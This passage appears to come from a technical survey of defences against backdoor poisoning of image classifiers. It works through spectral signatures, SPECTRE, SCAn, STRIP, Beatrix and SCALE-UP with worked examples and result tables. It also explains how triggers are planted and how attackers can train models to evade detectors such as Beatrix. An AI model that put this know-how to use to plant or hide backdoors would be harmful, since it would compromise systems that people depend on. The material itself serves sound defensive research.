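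The published proof mistakenly treats the poison as further from the class mean than the clean examples by the whole gap. The difference is only 1 − 2ε of the gap, because the clean mean also differs from the class mean. The constant 6 leaves enough slack to absorb this error up to about 5% poison, but the lemma can fail for larger shares. For example, ε = 20% and a gap of 5.5σ just meet the condition. If a fifth of the clean examples lie 2σ from their mean on the side away from the poison, and a fifth of the poisoned examples lie 2σ from theirs on the side facing the clean ones, the clean outliers are 3.1σ from the class mean and the poisoned ones only 2.4σ. No cut-off then meets the definition. A larger constant would repair the lemma for any fixed share below one half.

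The method fails when poison makes up half of the class. The two groups are then equally far from the class mean, so squared distance cannot separate them, however large the gap between them. This probably explains a result that Tamang reports without explanation. He stamped a small white square on CIFAR-10 images and measured how often a poisoned image ranked above a clean one, where 50% is chance. The figure was 93% when poison made up 9% of the target class, 81% at a third, and 54.5% at half, even though the backdoor worked on 97% of triggered inputs.

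Most of the first drop comes from how Tamang measures the ranking. He converts the scores to percentiles within each class, so the top-ranked images in the nine clean classes tie with the poisoned images. Even a perfect detector would get only about 96%, 85% and 78% in the three cases. The detector itself fails at one half, where the result is far below that ceiling.

The lemma describes whole distributions, but a defender has a limited number of examples. For that case, Tran and colleagues prove a version that requires ‖Δ‖² ≥ 10σ²/ε and on the order of d log n/ε examples, where d is the number of neurons and n is the number of examples in the class. CIFAR-10 has far too few images to meet this requirement. *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) used feature vectors of 4,096 numbers, so with 5% poison d/ε alone is about 82,000, while each class has 5,000 images.

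### A worked example: planes labelled as birds

Tran and colleagues published enough figures on one attack to test the lemma, though they did not test it themselves. They put a grey pixel on photographs of planes and labelled them "bird". The mean of the bird class moved by 6.194, and the top singular value of M rose from 1,194 to 1,613. The calculation below assumes that they added 500 planes to 5,000 birds, as in their plots of the scores.

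The poisoned share ε is then 500/5,500, or 1/11. Adding the planes moves the class mean by ε‖Δ‖, which is 6.194 here, so ‖Δ‖ is 6.194 × 11, or about 68, and ‖Δ‖² is about 4,600. We take σ² to be the variance of the clean birds along the top direction, which is the squared singular value divided by the number of images: 1,194²/5,000, or about 285. The lemma requires ‖Δ‖² to be at least 6 × 285 × 11, or about 18,800.

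The actual value of ‖Δ‖² is only a quarter of that, but the lemma's condition is sufficient for separation, not necessary, and detection still works. In each of the five attacks on the bird class with 500 poisoned images, at most seven of them remained after the deletions.

The lemma's requirement is so strong partly because Chebyshev's inequality has to hold for the worst possible distribution. With a share of 1/11, the inequality allows 9% of a group to lie more than 3.3σ from the mean, compared with about 0.1% in a normal distribution. The lemma also covers the case where clean images vary as much along Δ as in any other direction.

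The covariance formula explains the success better. The planes add a variance of ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖², about 384, along the line from birds to planes. This exceeds the variance of 285 along the clean birds' own main direction, so the poison largely determines v. The published singular values are consistent with this explanation. They give the poisoned class a variance of about 473 along its top direction and about 265 along its second, which is close to the clean birds' 285.

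Two details of the table are unclear, but neither affects the conclusion. The first is the number of planes. It cannot be 250, because the same shift in the mean would then imply a poison term of 767, while the variance along the top direction would be only 496. The second is what the figures represent. The caption describes them as singular values of the covariance matrix, but the text describes them as singular values of the centred feature vectors. The calculation follows the text. On the caption's reading, the lemma would require four times as much again.

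### Results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues tested the method on 18 attacks, each with 250 poisoned images and again with 500. The trigger was a single pixel, an X or an L, in most cases with a random colour and position. The network was a ResNet, a common type of image classifier, and the feature vectors came from its second-to-last block. They chose that layer because using it removed the most poisoned images on average. A real defender could not have known this, but they report that many of the later layers worked.

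These are some of the results. The last column shows how often a network trained on clean data misclassifies the same triggered images as the target class.

| Target class | Poisoned images | Attack success before | Poisoned images left | Attack success after retraining | Clean network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird | 250 | 74.2% | 57 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| Bird | 500 | 89.8% | 7 | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Cat | 250 | 83.3% | 24 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
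| Cat | 500 | 92.0% | 0 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Frog | 250 | 88.8% | 10 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Frog | 500 | 93.7% | 3 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Horse | 250 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Horse | 500 | 99.8% | 0 | 1.2% | 0.8% |

The method removed every poisoned image in 20 of the 36 runs. In all 36, the attack success rate after retraining was within 1.5 percentage points of the clean network's. Two attacks on the cat class still had success rates of about 8%, but a clean network made the same misclassifications about as often, so they were not caused by a surviving backdoor.

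In five runs, more than 2% of the poisoned images survived the deletions. All five used 250 poisoned images and started with an attack success rate below 90%. A plausible explanation from the theory is that a network that has learned the trigger weakly probably gives it less weight in its features, which makes Δ shorter. If so, the method would tend to miss poison that does less damage, and the 57 poisoned images left in the bird class were not enough to restore the backdoor.

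A conference reviewer pointed out that the paper presents 250 images as enough to plant a backdoor, but later reports that they were not enough for its two illustrated attacks. In these results, the success rate with 250 images ranged from 74.2% to 99.8%, so whether 250 is enough depends on the trigger and the classes. Tran and colleagues also tested a VGG network, an older design, but only with 500 poisoned images, because 250 often failed to plant the backdoor. At most 23 poisoned images were left after the deletions, and the attacks again stopped working.

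The same procedure failed when Tran and colleagues applied it to the images' pixels instead of the features. One altered pixel adds very little variance to photographs that differ in colour, background and pose. During training, the network learns that this pixel determines the label, and its later layers amplify the difference. Tran and colleagues also tried simpler statistics on the features. The lengths of the feature vectors overlapped heavily between clean and poisoned images, and so did their projections onto a random direction.

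A class with distinct subgroups might defeat the method, because the main direction could run from one subgroup to another. To test this, Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a "pets" class. When they poisoned it with cars, the method removed every poisoned image in all eight runs. When they labelled triggered pets as cars, at most six poisoned images remained, and retraining reduced the attack success rate to 0.3% or less in every run.

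The pets test is encouraging but easy, because cats and dogs look fairly alike. The reviewer had suggested a class of mammals that includes bears, and remained concerned that nobody had tested classes with strongly distinct subgroups or harmless outliers.

### The link to 2-means

The term ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² also determines when plain 2-means will find the poison. 2-means minimises the squared distances to its two centres, so it chooses the split that removes the most variance. Separating the poison from the clean examples removes ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² per example.

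The main alternative is to cut the clean examples in half across their main direction. Suppose they form a bell-shaped cloud with variance λ along that direction. The two halves then have their means at a distance of √(2λ/π) on either side of the centre, so the cut removes (2/π)λ, or about 64% of λ. Plain 2-means should therefore isolate the poison roughly when

ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖² > (2/π)λ.

For the birds and planes, the left side is 384 and the right side is 182, so 2-means should find the planes. If the gap stayed the same with fewer planes, 2-means should stop finding them once they made up less than about 4% of the class.

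By this calculation, 2-means should do at least as well as spectral scoring when the clean examples vary little along Δ, since v turns towards the poison only when the poison term reaches about λ itself. But the calculation is idealised, because real features are not bell-shaped and the best split may lie between the two. It also ignores the independent component analysis that Chen and colleagues use before clustering, which rescales its components to equal variance. Directions with large clean variance then lose their advantage, which may help explain why they got better results with it than with principal component analysis, which normally leaves the variances unchanged.

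To compare the two detectors, Hayase and colleagues put a single-pixel trigger on photographs of trucks, labelled them "deer" and let each detector delete 1.5 times the true number of poisoned images, all from the deer class. They helped 2-means, which ran after principal component analysis, by always choosing the cluster with the higher share of poison, and deleted images from it at random until they reached that number.

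| Poisoned images | Removed by spectral scoring | Removed by 2-means | Attack success, no defence | After spectral scoring | After 2-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 471 | 375 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% |
| 250 | 103 | 54 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% |
| 125 | 0 | 11 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% |

With 500 poisoned images, both detectors found most of the poison, but only spectral scoring stopped the attack, probably because it ranks examples by how extreme they are. Clustering with 2-means didn't show which images in the suspicious cluster to delete first, and half of those drawn from it were clean. The test may be a little unfair to 2-means, since a defender who trusted the clustering would delete the whole cluster.

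With 125 poisoned images, spectral scoring did worse than chance. It removed none of them, while deleting the same number of deer images at random would have removed about five. The direction v reflected ordinary variation among the deer, and the poisoned images lay near the middle of that variation, where scores are lowest. After the deletion, the retrained network had a higher attack success rate than the original.

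The pattern was similar for nine other pairs of classes. With 500 poisoned images, spectral scoring removed more poisoned images than 2-means in eight pairs, and with 125 it removed fewer in six. But even with 500, it brought the attack success rate below 5% in only three pairs, which is much worse than in the original experiments. Both sets of experiments used similar ResNets and features from a late layer, so the method must be sensitive to details of the trigger, the classes or the training that neither paper isolates.

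Hayase and colleagues attribute the failures to relying on the single direction v. In their data, the poisoned images often differed from the clean ones along a direction in which clean images vary little, while v followed another direction in which clean images vary a lot. *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) addresses this problem by scoring examples along the top ten singular vectors at once. Hayase and colleagues instead estimate how the clean examples vary and rescale the features accordingly before looking for outliers.

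## Estimating clean variation before looking for poison

Spectral scoring misses poison when the top singular vector v follows ordinary variation among the clean examples. Two later detectors, SPECTRE and SCAn, therefore estimate how clean examples vary and then discount that variation.

Suppose a class contains 950 real speed-limit signs and 50 stickered stop signs, and the layer has two neurons that are uncorrelated within each group. One responds to brightness, and its activation has a variance of 100 within each group because some photographs were taken at noon and others at dusk. The other responds to yellow squares. Its activation has a variance of only 1 within each group, but its average is 6 higher for the stickered signs.

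By the mixture formula, the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 1.71 to the yellow neuron's variance, bringing it to 2.71. The brightness neuron still has a variance of 100, so v points along brightness, where the two groups look the same. If the defender deletes the 75 images with the highest scores, only about four will be stickered signs, the same number as in a random 75.

Yet the yellow neuron separates the groups almost perfectly, since the gap of 6 is six times the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of the clean images. The defender can divide each activation by its standard deviation among the clean images, which is 10 for brightness and 1 for yellow. The variances become 1 and 2.71, so v now points along yellow. The stickered signs score 33.5 on average and the real ones 1.1.

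Whitening rescales the feature vectors so that the clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. When neurons are correlated, the defender does this by replacing each feature vector h with Σ_D^(−1/2)(h − μ_D), where μ_D and Σ_D are the mean and covariance of the clean examples.

### Why an ordinary covariance estimate fails

The defender doesn't know which examples are clean, so they cannot compute Σ_D directly. If they use the covariance of the whole class instead, they divide the yellow activation by √2.71 rather than 1, and both neurons then have a variance of 1. Whitening any class with its own covariance makes its variance equal in every direction, so v becomes meaningless.

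The distance from the class mean still carries a weak signal. After whitening with the whole class's covariance, the squared distance from the class mean to the poisoned mean is always below (1 − ε)/ε, or 19 for 5% poison, however large the original gap. In the example it is 12, compared with 32.5 after whitening with the clean covariance. With 60 neurons instead of two, the squared distances of normally distributed clean images would average about 60 with a standard deviation of about 11, so an extra 12 would be hard to notice.

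SPECTRE (Hayase and colleagues, 2021) uses robust statistics to estimate the clean mean and covariance from the contaminated class. High variance alone is not evidence of poison, because the clean variance is unknown. The estimator therefore uses the shape of the data, on the assumption that clean feature vectors follow a normal distribution, whose variance determines how many examples should lie far from the centre.

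In the example, about 4% of the data points lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, and nearly all of these are stickered signs. A normal distribution with the same variance of 2.71 would have about 0.3% that far out. The estimator removes such outliers, recomputes the covariance and repeats until the data have no more outliers than a normal distribution would. The yellow neuron's variance then falls towards 1. A similar procedure estimates the mean.

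The theoretical guarantee for this estimator requires on the order of d²/ε² examples, where d is the number of neurons. With 4,096 neurons, d² alone is about 17 million, while a CIFAR-10 class has 5,000 clean images. SPECTRE therefore keeps only the k directions in which the class varies most. The poison's direction may be lost if k is too small, but a k that is too large includes directions in which clean features are far from normally distributed, and the estimator can fail.

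No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of the poison on average but none in the worst case, and with k = 100 it removed 86.8% on average and 4% in the worst case. Hayase and colleagues instead run the detector for each k, whiten the class using the examples it keeps, and choose the k that gives the highest average outlier score, since poison should stand out most when it has been excluded from the covariance estimate. This raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%, close to the results of choosing k with knowledge of the poison. The guarantee still doesn't strictly apply, since even 60 directions and 5% poison would require over a million examples, ignoring constants.

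### The quantum-entropy score

After whitening, SPECTRE gives each example a quantum-entropy (QUE) score. Let h̃ be the whitened feature vector, Σ̃ the covariance matrix of all the whitened examples, including the poison, and I the identity matrix, which is what Σ̃ would be without poison. The score is

τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here ‖Σ̃‖ is the variance along the top direction, exp is the matrix exponential, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The name comes from quantum entropy, which appears in the optimisation problem that Q/trace(Q) solves.

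The formula is a weighted average of squared distances that gives more weight to directions with more excess variance. In the example, brightness has no excess variance and yellow has the most, so with α = 4 their weights are e⁰ = 1 and e⁴ ≈ 55. A direction with half as much excess variance as yellow would have a weight of e², or about 7.

Setting α to 0 weights all directions equally and gives the squared length of h̃ divided by k. As α grows towards infinity, only the top direction counts, as in ordinary spectral scoring. Hayase and colleagues used α = 4 throughout. They compared these choices on CIFAR-10 images with one, two or three trigger pixels, each time deleting 1.5 times as many images as had been poisoned. The last three columns show how many poisoned images remained.

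| Poisoned images | Trigger pixels | Squared length (α = 0) | QUE (α = 4) | Top direction only (α = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 118 |
| 250 | 2 | 69 | 30 | 97 |
| 62 | 3 | 22 | 5 | 5 |

The first row shows that whitening is not always enough for ordinary spectral scoring. The 500 poisoned images varied widely, which pulled the top direction about 36 degrees away from the line between the clean and poisoned means. With 62 poisoned images, the signal lay mostly along one direction, and scoring by squared length diluted it by including the other directions. The paper's full results list 13 remaining images for QUE in the second row instead of 30, but QUE does best with either figure.

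### What SPECTRE achieved

To find the target class, SPECTRE computes the average QUE score for every class and picks the class with the highest. This choice was correct for every attack with a success rate above 33%. SPECTRE then deletes images from that class only, so it loses far less clean data than spectral scoring, which deletes from all ten classes. However, it picks a class even if the dataset is clean, and it would overlook a second target class. The defender still has to guess the number of poisoned examples.

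With the true number of poisoned examples supplied, SPECTRE did much better than spectral scoring on trucks labelled "deer". The wave trigger in this table is a faint striped pattern over the whole image.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed by spectral scoring | Removed by SPECTRE | Attack success, no defence | After SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel | 500 | 471 | 500 | 94.2% | 0.0% |
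| Pixel | 250 | 103 | 249 | 89.0% | 0.1% |
| Pixel | 125 | 0 | 122 | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Wave | 500 | 19 | 493 | 97.5% | 0.4% |
| Wave | 125 | 0 | 123 | 91.2% | 0.0% |

It also removed every poisoned image in three kinds of clean-label attack with 62 to 500 poisoned images. Spectral scoring found all the poisoned images when there were 500 but none when there were 62. Both methods can detect clean-label poison because neither checks whether the labels are right.

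For nine other pairs of classes, SPECTRE removed at least 94% of the poison when the trigger was a single pixel. It was less reliable with three-pixel triggers. In six of the 18 three-pixel runs, the attack success rate after retraining was above 10%. In the worst run it was 66.8%, because SPECTRE had removed only one of the 125 poisoned images. Hayase and colleagues suspect that the network had already merged the clean and poisoned features before the layer they examined. They trained only one network per poisoned dataset, so some variation between runs may be due to chance.

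Later results were also mixed. In *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023), for example, SPECTRE's accuracy varied widely between datasets.

### When robust estimation provably works

The 2021 paper had a guarantee for the covariance estimate but none for finding the poison. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*, supplied one. They assume that the clean and poisoned feature vectors both follow normal distributions and that the poisoned ones vary less than the clean ones in every direction. Let ρ be the length of the gap between the means after whitening with the clean covariance, and let ξ < 1 bound the variance of the whitened poison. If

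ρ ≥ c√(log(1/ε) + ξ)

for a suitable constant c, and there are enough examples, filtering reduces the poisoned share from ε to at most a constant times ε³. Higher powers are possible with larger constants.

The lemma of Tran and colleagues measures the gap against the largest variance in any direction, which in the example is the variance of brightness and has nothing to do with the sticker. The new condition uses only the clean variation along the gap. The gap it requires also grows more slowly as poison becomes rarer. If the share of poison falls from 5% to 0.5%, the old lemma requires a gap 3.2 times as long, while the new theorem requires one about 1.3 times as long.

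In return, the theorem requires normal distributions and on the order of d²/ε³ examples, whereas the old lemma allows any distribution. The theorem's assumption about the poison's variance seems to fail in the attack with 500 single-pixel images, where the poison varied more than the clean images in many directions. SPECTRE still found all the poison, so the theorem's conditions are not necessary for the defence to succeed.

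Wang and colleagues also found that SPECTRE can fail over time in federated learning, where many clients train a shared model on their own data, often for as long as the model is in use. When 15% of clients were malicious, a version of SPECTRE that filtered clients by their average feature vectors removed much of the poison in each round, but the model gradually learned the backdoor from the rest. After 1,200 rounds, the attack success rate on handwritten characters was 99%. Wang and colleagues reduced it to 0.7% by training a second model from scratch with SPECTRE's filter, stopping its training early, and using its prediction whenever the first model predicted the target class.

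### SCAn: borrowing the variation from other classes

Tang and colleagues tackled the same problem in 2019 with SCAn (statistical contamination analyser), a detector designed for source-specific backdoors. In their traffic-sign networks, the poisoned images from such attacks mixed with the clean ones along the two main directions of the target class, and the silhouette scores of poisoned and clean classes overlapped.

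An attacker who poisons one class can easily change how that class looks in feature space, but has little influence on the others. SCAn therefore learns what ordinary variation looks like from all the classes together. It treats each feature vector as a sum,

h = m + e,

where m is the identity of the class, a vector common to all its members, and e is the variation of the individual image. The crucial assumption is that e has the same distribution in every class. In face recognition, for instance, each person is a class, and a smile should change everyone's features in much the same way.

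The defender first uses a clean reference set to estimate S, the covariance of e, with an expectation-maximisation algorithm. The algorithm alternates between estimating the identities and variations from the current covariances and updating the covariances from those estimates. SCAn then fits two models to each class in the training set, one with a single centre m and one with two groups that have centres m₁ and m₂ and the same covariance S. To find the groups, SCAn essentially runs 2-means on features whitened with S. It starts from a random split, computes the two centres, reassigns each example to the nearer centre, and repeats.

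A likelihood-ratio test then compares how well the two models explain the class. Because both use S, the test statistic reduces to

J = Σ [(h − m)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m) − (h − m_g)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m_g)],

where m_g is the centre of the group that contains h, and the sum runs over all examples in the class. J is the amount by which the split reduces the total squared distance in whitened space.

For the 1,000 signs in the example, separating the stickered ones gives J = 1,000 × 1.71 = 1,710. A clean class of the same size would still have a J of about 640, because splitting any set of points in half shortens the distances to the centres. SCAn therefore compares J across classes. It divides each value's distance from the median by a number based on the typical distance, and reports a class as poisoned if the result exceeds e² (about 7.4).

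This comparison needs several classes, most of them clean. With only two, both values are equally far from the median, so neither can reach the threshold. The rule therefore could not find poison in a dataset that sorts X-rays into "normal" and "pneumonia". As printed, J is also a sum rather than an average, which makes large classes more likely to be flagged.

### SCAn's results and the clean data it needs

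Tang and colleagues first used 10% of each dataset as clean data, and SCAn identified the target class on traffic signs, faces and ImageNet photographs. They report that 0.3% was still enough. On the German traffic signs, that would be about 118 images for 43 classes. This is too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for 512 neurons without some adjustment, which the paper doesn't describe. Detection still worked when up to 17% of the images in each class of the clean set were poisoned.

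To compare SCAn with activation clustering, Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 backdoored traffic-sign networks and 320 CIFAR-10 networks for each type of attack, and gave SCAn 1,000 clean images. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the poisoned classes, neither detector flagged any clean classes under ordinary attacks. Under source-specific attacks, activation clustering flagged 77.5% of the clean traffic-sign classes and 21.1% of the clean CIFAR-10 classes, while SCAn flagged 0.15% of the clean traffic-sign classes and no clean CIFAR-10 classes. Tang and colleagues say that spectral signatures also fail, but give no figures.

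Attacks on many classes at once are harder for SCAn to detect. With a clean set of 1% of the data, it began to miss target classes when there were eight or more triggers, each with its own target. On the traffic signs, it could handle 21 target classes out of 43, but only with a clean set of 18% of the data.

Some clean classes may also violate the assumption of shared variation. A class of warning signs that includes pedestrian crossings and traffic lights varies in ways that a class of stop signs does not, so two groups may describe it better than one. Tang and colleagues saw a mild case of this in their face data, where people with both baby and adult photographs scored higher than other clean classes, though still well below the poisoned ones.

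A defender with trusted images can use SCAn without estimating the amount of poison. SPECTRE requires that estimate but works without trusted images. The recent detector *SCR* also uses trusted images but builds a separate clean baseline for each example. Its paper reports better results than both SCAn and SPECTRE.

### Combining spectral signatures with activation clustering

Combining the older detectors might also remedy their weaknesses. Tamang tested this in September 2026 on CIFAR-10 and on PneumoniaMNIST, whose 4,708 training images are small chest X-rays labelled "normal" or "pneumonia". He stamped a white square on some of the pneumonia X-rays and relabelled them "normal". The poisoned images made up 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the whole training set, and he trained five networks for each setting.

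The fused score is the average of an example's spectral score, expressed as a percentile within its class, and its cluster score, which is 1 if the example belongs to a suspicious cluster and 0 if not. A cluster is suspicious if it is the smaller of the two in its class and holds at most 35% of the class. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a poisoned image scores higher than a clean one, with ties counted as half.

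| Dataset | Poisoned share of training set | Spectral ranking | Clustering, true positive rate | Fused ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 98.6% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| X-rays | 5% | 94.0% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| X-rays | 10% | 89.4% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 93.4% | 91.6% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 81.1% | 96.0% | 96.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 54.5% | 0.0% | 54.5% |

Fusion beat spectral scoring in five of the six settings, but on the X-rays this is mostly because converting spectral scores to percentiles within each class limits how well they can rank examples overall. Even a perfect spectral detector would score only about 98.6%, 94.1% and 90.0% in the three X-ray settings, almost exactly what Tamang measured. Spectral scoring had already found nearly all the poison within the target class, and the clustering flag mainly helped by identifying that class.

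Tamang concludes that the study does not establish whether fusion beats clustering alone, because he measured them differently. But clustering's yes-or-no flags can also be scored as a ranking, using half of (100% + true positive rate − false positive rate). On the X-rays with 10% poison, clustering flagged no clean images and scored 99.8%, slightly better than fusion. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, clustering scored at most 95.8%, so fusion was better by at least one percentage point, a small gain in one setting.

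He also tried combining the two detectors by flagging only images that were both in a suspicious cluster and in the top tenth of their class by spectral score. In the one run he reports in detail, this caught 61.7% of the poison, while clustering alone caught all of it with no false positives. Poison made up 16% of the target class, so the top-tenth cutoff could catch at most 145 of the 235 poisoned images.

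On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 data, clustering gave different results for five networks that differed only in their random seed. It flagged no images for three of them, but 3.5% and 3.0% of the images for the other two. A defender who trains a single network could therefore get well over a thousand false alarms by chance.

Fusion could not help on CIFAR-10 with 10% poison because both detectors failed. Poison made up half of the target class. Spectral scoring fails at that proportion, and an even split exceeds the 35% limit for a suspicious cluster. SCAn's test might still have flagged the class, since its statistic J is largest for a given gap when the two groups are equal in size. But the defender would have needed trusted images to tell which half was the poison.

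## Detecting triggered inputs while the model is running

Activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn detect poisoned examples by comparing the examples in a class with one another. But a car that encounters a stop sign with a trigger sticker on it has only one image to check and must respond immediately, often using a model that another company trained. The image's only label is the model's own prediction, "speed limit", which is the label the attacker chose.

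Some run-time detectors alter the input or the model and check whether the prediction stays the same. Others compare the input's activations with those of a few trusted images.

### STRIP: blending the input with other images

A trigger that works on any image is useful to an attacker, but it also makes the model's prediction depend little on the rest of the image. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses this to detect triggered inputs. If we lay a half-transparent photograph over a clean stop sign, the model should become less sure of its answer. If the stop sign has a yellow sticker that acts as the trigger, the model should keep predicting "speed limit".

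STRIP draws N clean images at random, blends each one with the input and runs the model on the N blends. For each blend, the model gives a probability yᵢ to every class i. The entropy of these probabilities measures the model's uncertainty in bits:

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ.

It is 0 if the model is certain and log₂ M if all M classes are equally likely. The input's score is the average over the blends,

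H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ,

and STRIP flags the input if H is at or below a threshold.

Suppose there are three classes and two blends. For a clean stop sign, the model might give probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25% on the first blend and 50%, 50% and 0% on the second. The entropies are 1.5 and 1 bits, so H = 1.25. For a stickered sign, it might give "speed limit" 98% and the other classes 1% each on both blends, so H is about 0.16. A threshold of 0.3 would separate the two signs.

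The defender sets the threshold from clean images alone. They compute H for each one, assume the values follow a normal distribution and choose an acceptable false positive rate, which Gao and colleagues call the false rejection rate. In one CIFAR-10 model, clean images had a mean H of 0.97 bits and a standard deviation of 0.30. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so a 1% false rejection rate gives a threshold of 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30, or about 0.27 bits.

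The normal distribution is only an approximation, since entropy cannot be negative. For one MNIST model, a target false-alarm rate of 0.05% gave a negative threshold. No input's entropy can fall below a negative threshold, so a defender who sets a very low target could end up with a detector that never flags anything.

The formula also differs from the usual explanation of STRIP, that a clean image's predicted class changes from blend to blend. H measures the uncertainty of the model's prediction for each blend separately. If a model classified one blend of a clean image as "stop" and the next as "warning", both with complete confidence, H would be 0 and STRIP would wrongly flag the image. Clean MNIST digits had an average H of only about 0.2 bits out of a possible 3.3, which may help explain why STRIP did worst on them.

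Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each setting, making 100 blends of each. At a false positive rate of 1%, STRIP missed 1.85% of the MNIST digits with a small square in the corner and none of those with a heart-shaped trigger. On CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs (GTSRB), it missed none, even at a false positive rate of 0.5%. It also detected images triggered by a faint Hello Kitty picture that covered the whole image. These were strong results in 2019, but every trigger was a fixed pattern that worked almost every time.

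STRIP needs the model's class probabilities and a small set of clean images, but not the weights. On the traffic signs, ten blends were enough. Processing them took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction, so running both in sequence takes about 2.3 times as long as the prediction alone.

The method fails when the trigger depends on the rest of the image. With a source-specific backdoor, the sticker works only on stop signs, and blending in another photograph makes the input look less like a stop sign. The backdoor may then stay inactive, so the prediction becomes as uncertain as for a clean image. Gao and colleagues built such a backdoor with seven source classes in CIFAR-10. They found that the entropies of triggered and clean images still differed overall, but concluded that a defender would need examples of triggered images to use this difference.

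### Beatrix: comparing activations with clean references

A defender who can read the model's activations does not need the trigger to keep working when the input is blended with other images. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced Beatrix, which checks whether an input activates the network in the same way as clean images of the class the model predicts. For example, if the model labels a stickered stop sign "speed limit", Beatrix compares the sign's activations with those of real speed-limit signs.

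Beatrix looks at how features occur together. A convolutional layer consists of channels, each of which is a grid of activations showing where in the image a certain feature appears. Let v be a matrix with one row for each of the n channels and one column for each position. The Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ.

Its entry for two channels is the sum, over all positions, of the product of their activations, so it is large if both channels are active in the same places.

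For example, suppose one channel responds to sharp edges and another to yellow, and the image has only two positions. A sign beside a yellow wall might give activations of (2, 0) for edges and (0, 2) for yellow. A sign with a yellow sticker might give (2, 0) for both. Each channel's average is the same in both images, but the off-diagonal entry of G is 0 in the first and 4 in the second.

Beatrix also uses higher-order versions, Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p), where vᵖ raises every activation to the power p. These give more weight to the strongest activations. Ma and colleagues found little benefit beyond p = 4.

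For each entry and class, the defender records the median over the clean images and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from that median. The normal range runs from min, the median minus 10 MADs, to max, the median plus 10 MADs. An entry s within the range scores 0, one above it scores (s − max)/max, and one below it scores (min − s)/min. In the example, if clean images have a median of 1 and a MAD of 0.1, the range is 0 to 2 and the sticker's entry of 4 scores (4 − 2)/2 = 1. The input's score is the average of these scores over all entries and orders.

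Medians suit this task because the defender has so few clean images. With 30 per class, the defender could not estimate a covariance matrix for thousands of entries, and a single odd image could distort a mean. To set the threshold, the defender repeatedly holds out some of the clean images, scores them against the rest and takes a high percentile of the scores, such as the 95th.

Ma and colleagues tested Beatrix on fixed triggers and on "dynamic" ones, which a second network generates for each image and which rarely work on other images. They compared it with STRIP, SCAn and SentiNet. SentiNet cuts out the most influential region of the input and pastes it onto other images. The table gives F1 scores.

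| Detector | Traffic signs, fixed | Traffic signs, dynamic | CIFAR-10, fixed | CIFAR-10, dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 91.9% | 29.7% | 91.7% | 28.3% |
| SentiNet | 93.8% | 0% | 93.5% | 0% |
| SCAn | 91.4% | 75.3% | 93.5% | 33.0% |
| Beatrix | 98.1% | 99.8% | 97.2% | 97.2% |

Half of the test images carried a trigger, a far higher share than in normal use, which flatters all four detectors.

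Beatrix needs no extra model runs because it uses activations that the model computes anyway. It took 35 microseconds per image, compared with 0.04 seconds for STRIP. SCAn took 13.6 seconds because it updates its model of the class for every new image. SCAn also needs about 50 triggered images before it becomes reliable, and by then an intruder could have passed a face-recognition gate dozens of times.

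Beatrix still worked when 5 of the 30 supposedly clean reference images per class were poisoned. It was weaker on speech and text. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 77.5% of triggered speech commands and between 75% and 90% of triggered text comments.

An attacker who controls training can also train a model specifically to evade Beatrix. Ma and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models this way. For one model, Beatrix detected only 14% of triggered images at a 1% false positive rate, but the model's clean accuracy fell to 69.5%, which a user would notice. A milder version of the attack kept clean accuracy at 89.8%, and Beatrix still detected only 51.7% of triggered images.

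### SCALE-UP: brightening the input

A customer who uses a model through a web service may see only the predicted label, without probabilities or activations. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, designed a detector for this situation. It multiplies every pixel value by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, caps the results at the maximum brightness and runs the model on the five copies. The score is the share of copies that keep the input's original label:

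SPC(x) = (number of copies with the same label as x) / 5.

A clean stop sign might keep its label in one of five copies and score 0.2, while one with a sticker might be labelled "speed limit" in all five and score 1. The detector flags inputs that score above a threshold.

Guo, Li and colleagues prove that scaled triggered images keep the target label in a simplified model of a network, but only as the number of poisoned examples approaches the number of clean ones. Real attacks use far fewer poisoned examples, so the evidence for the method comes from experiments. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered input looks more suspicious than a random clean one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP scored 0.971 on a fixed patch, 0.918 on WaNet (a trigger that slightly warps the whole image) and 0.945 on ISSBA (an invisible trigger that differs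 from image to image). STRIP scored 0.989 on the patch, but 0.475 on WaNet and 0.498 on ISSBA.

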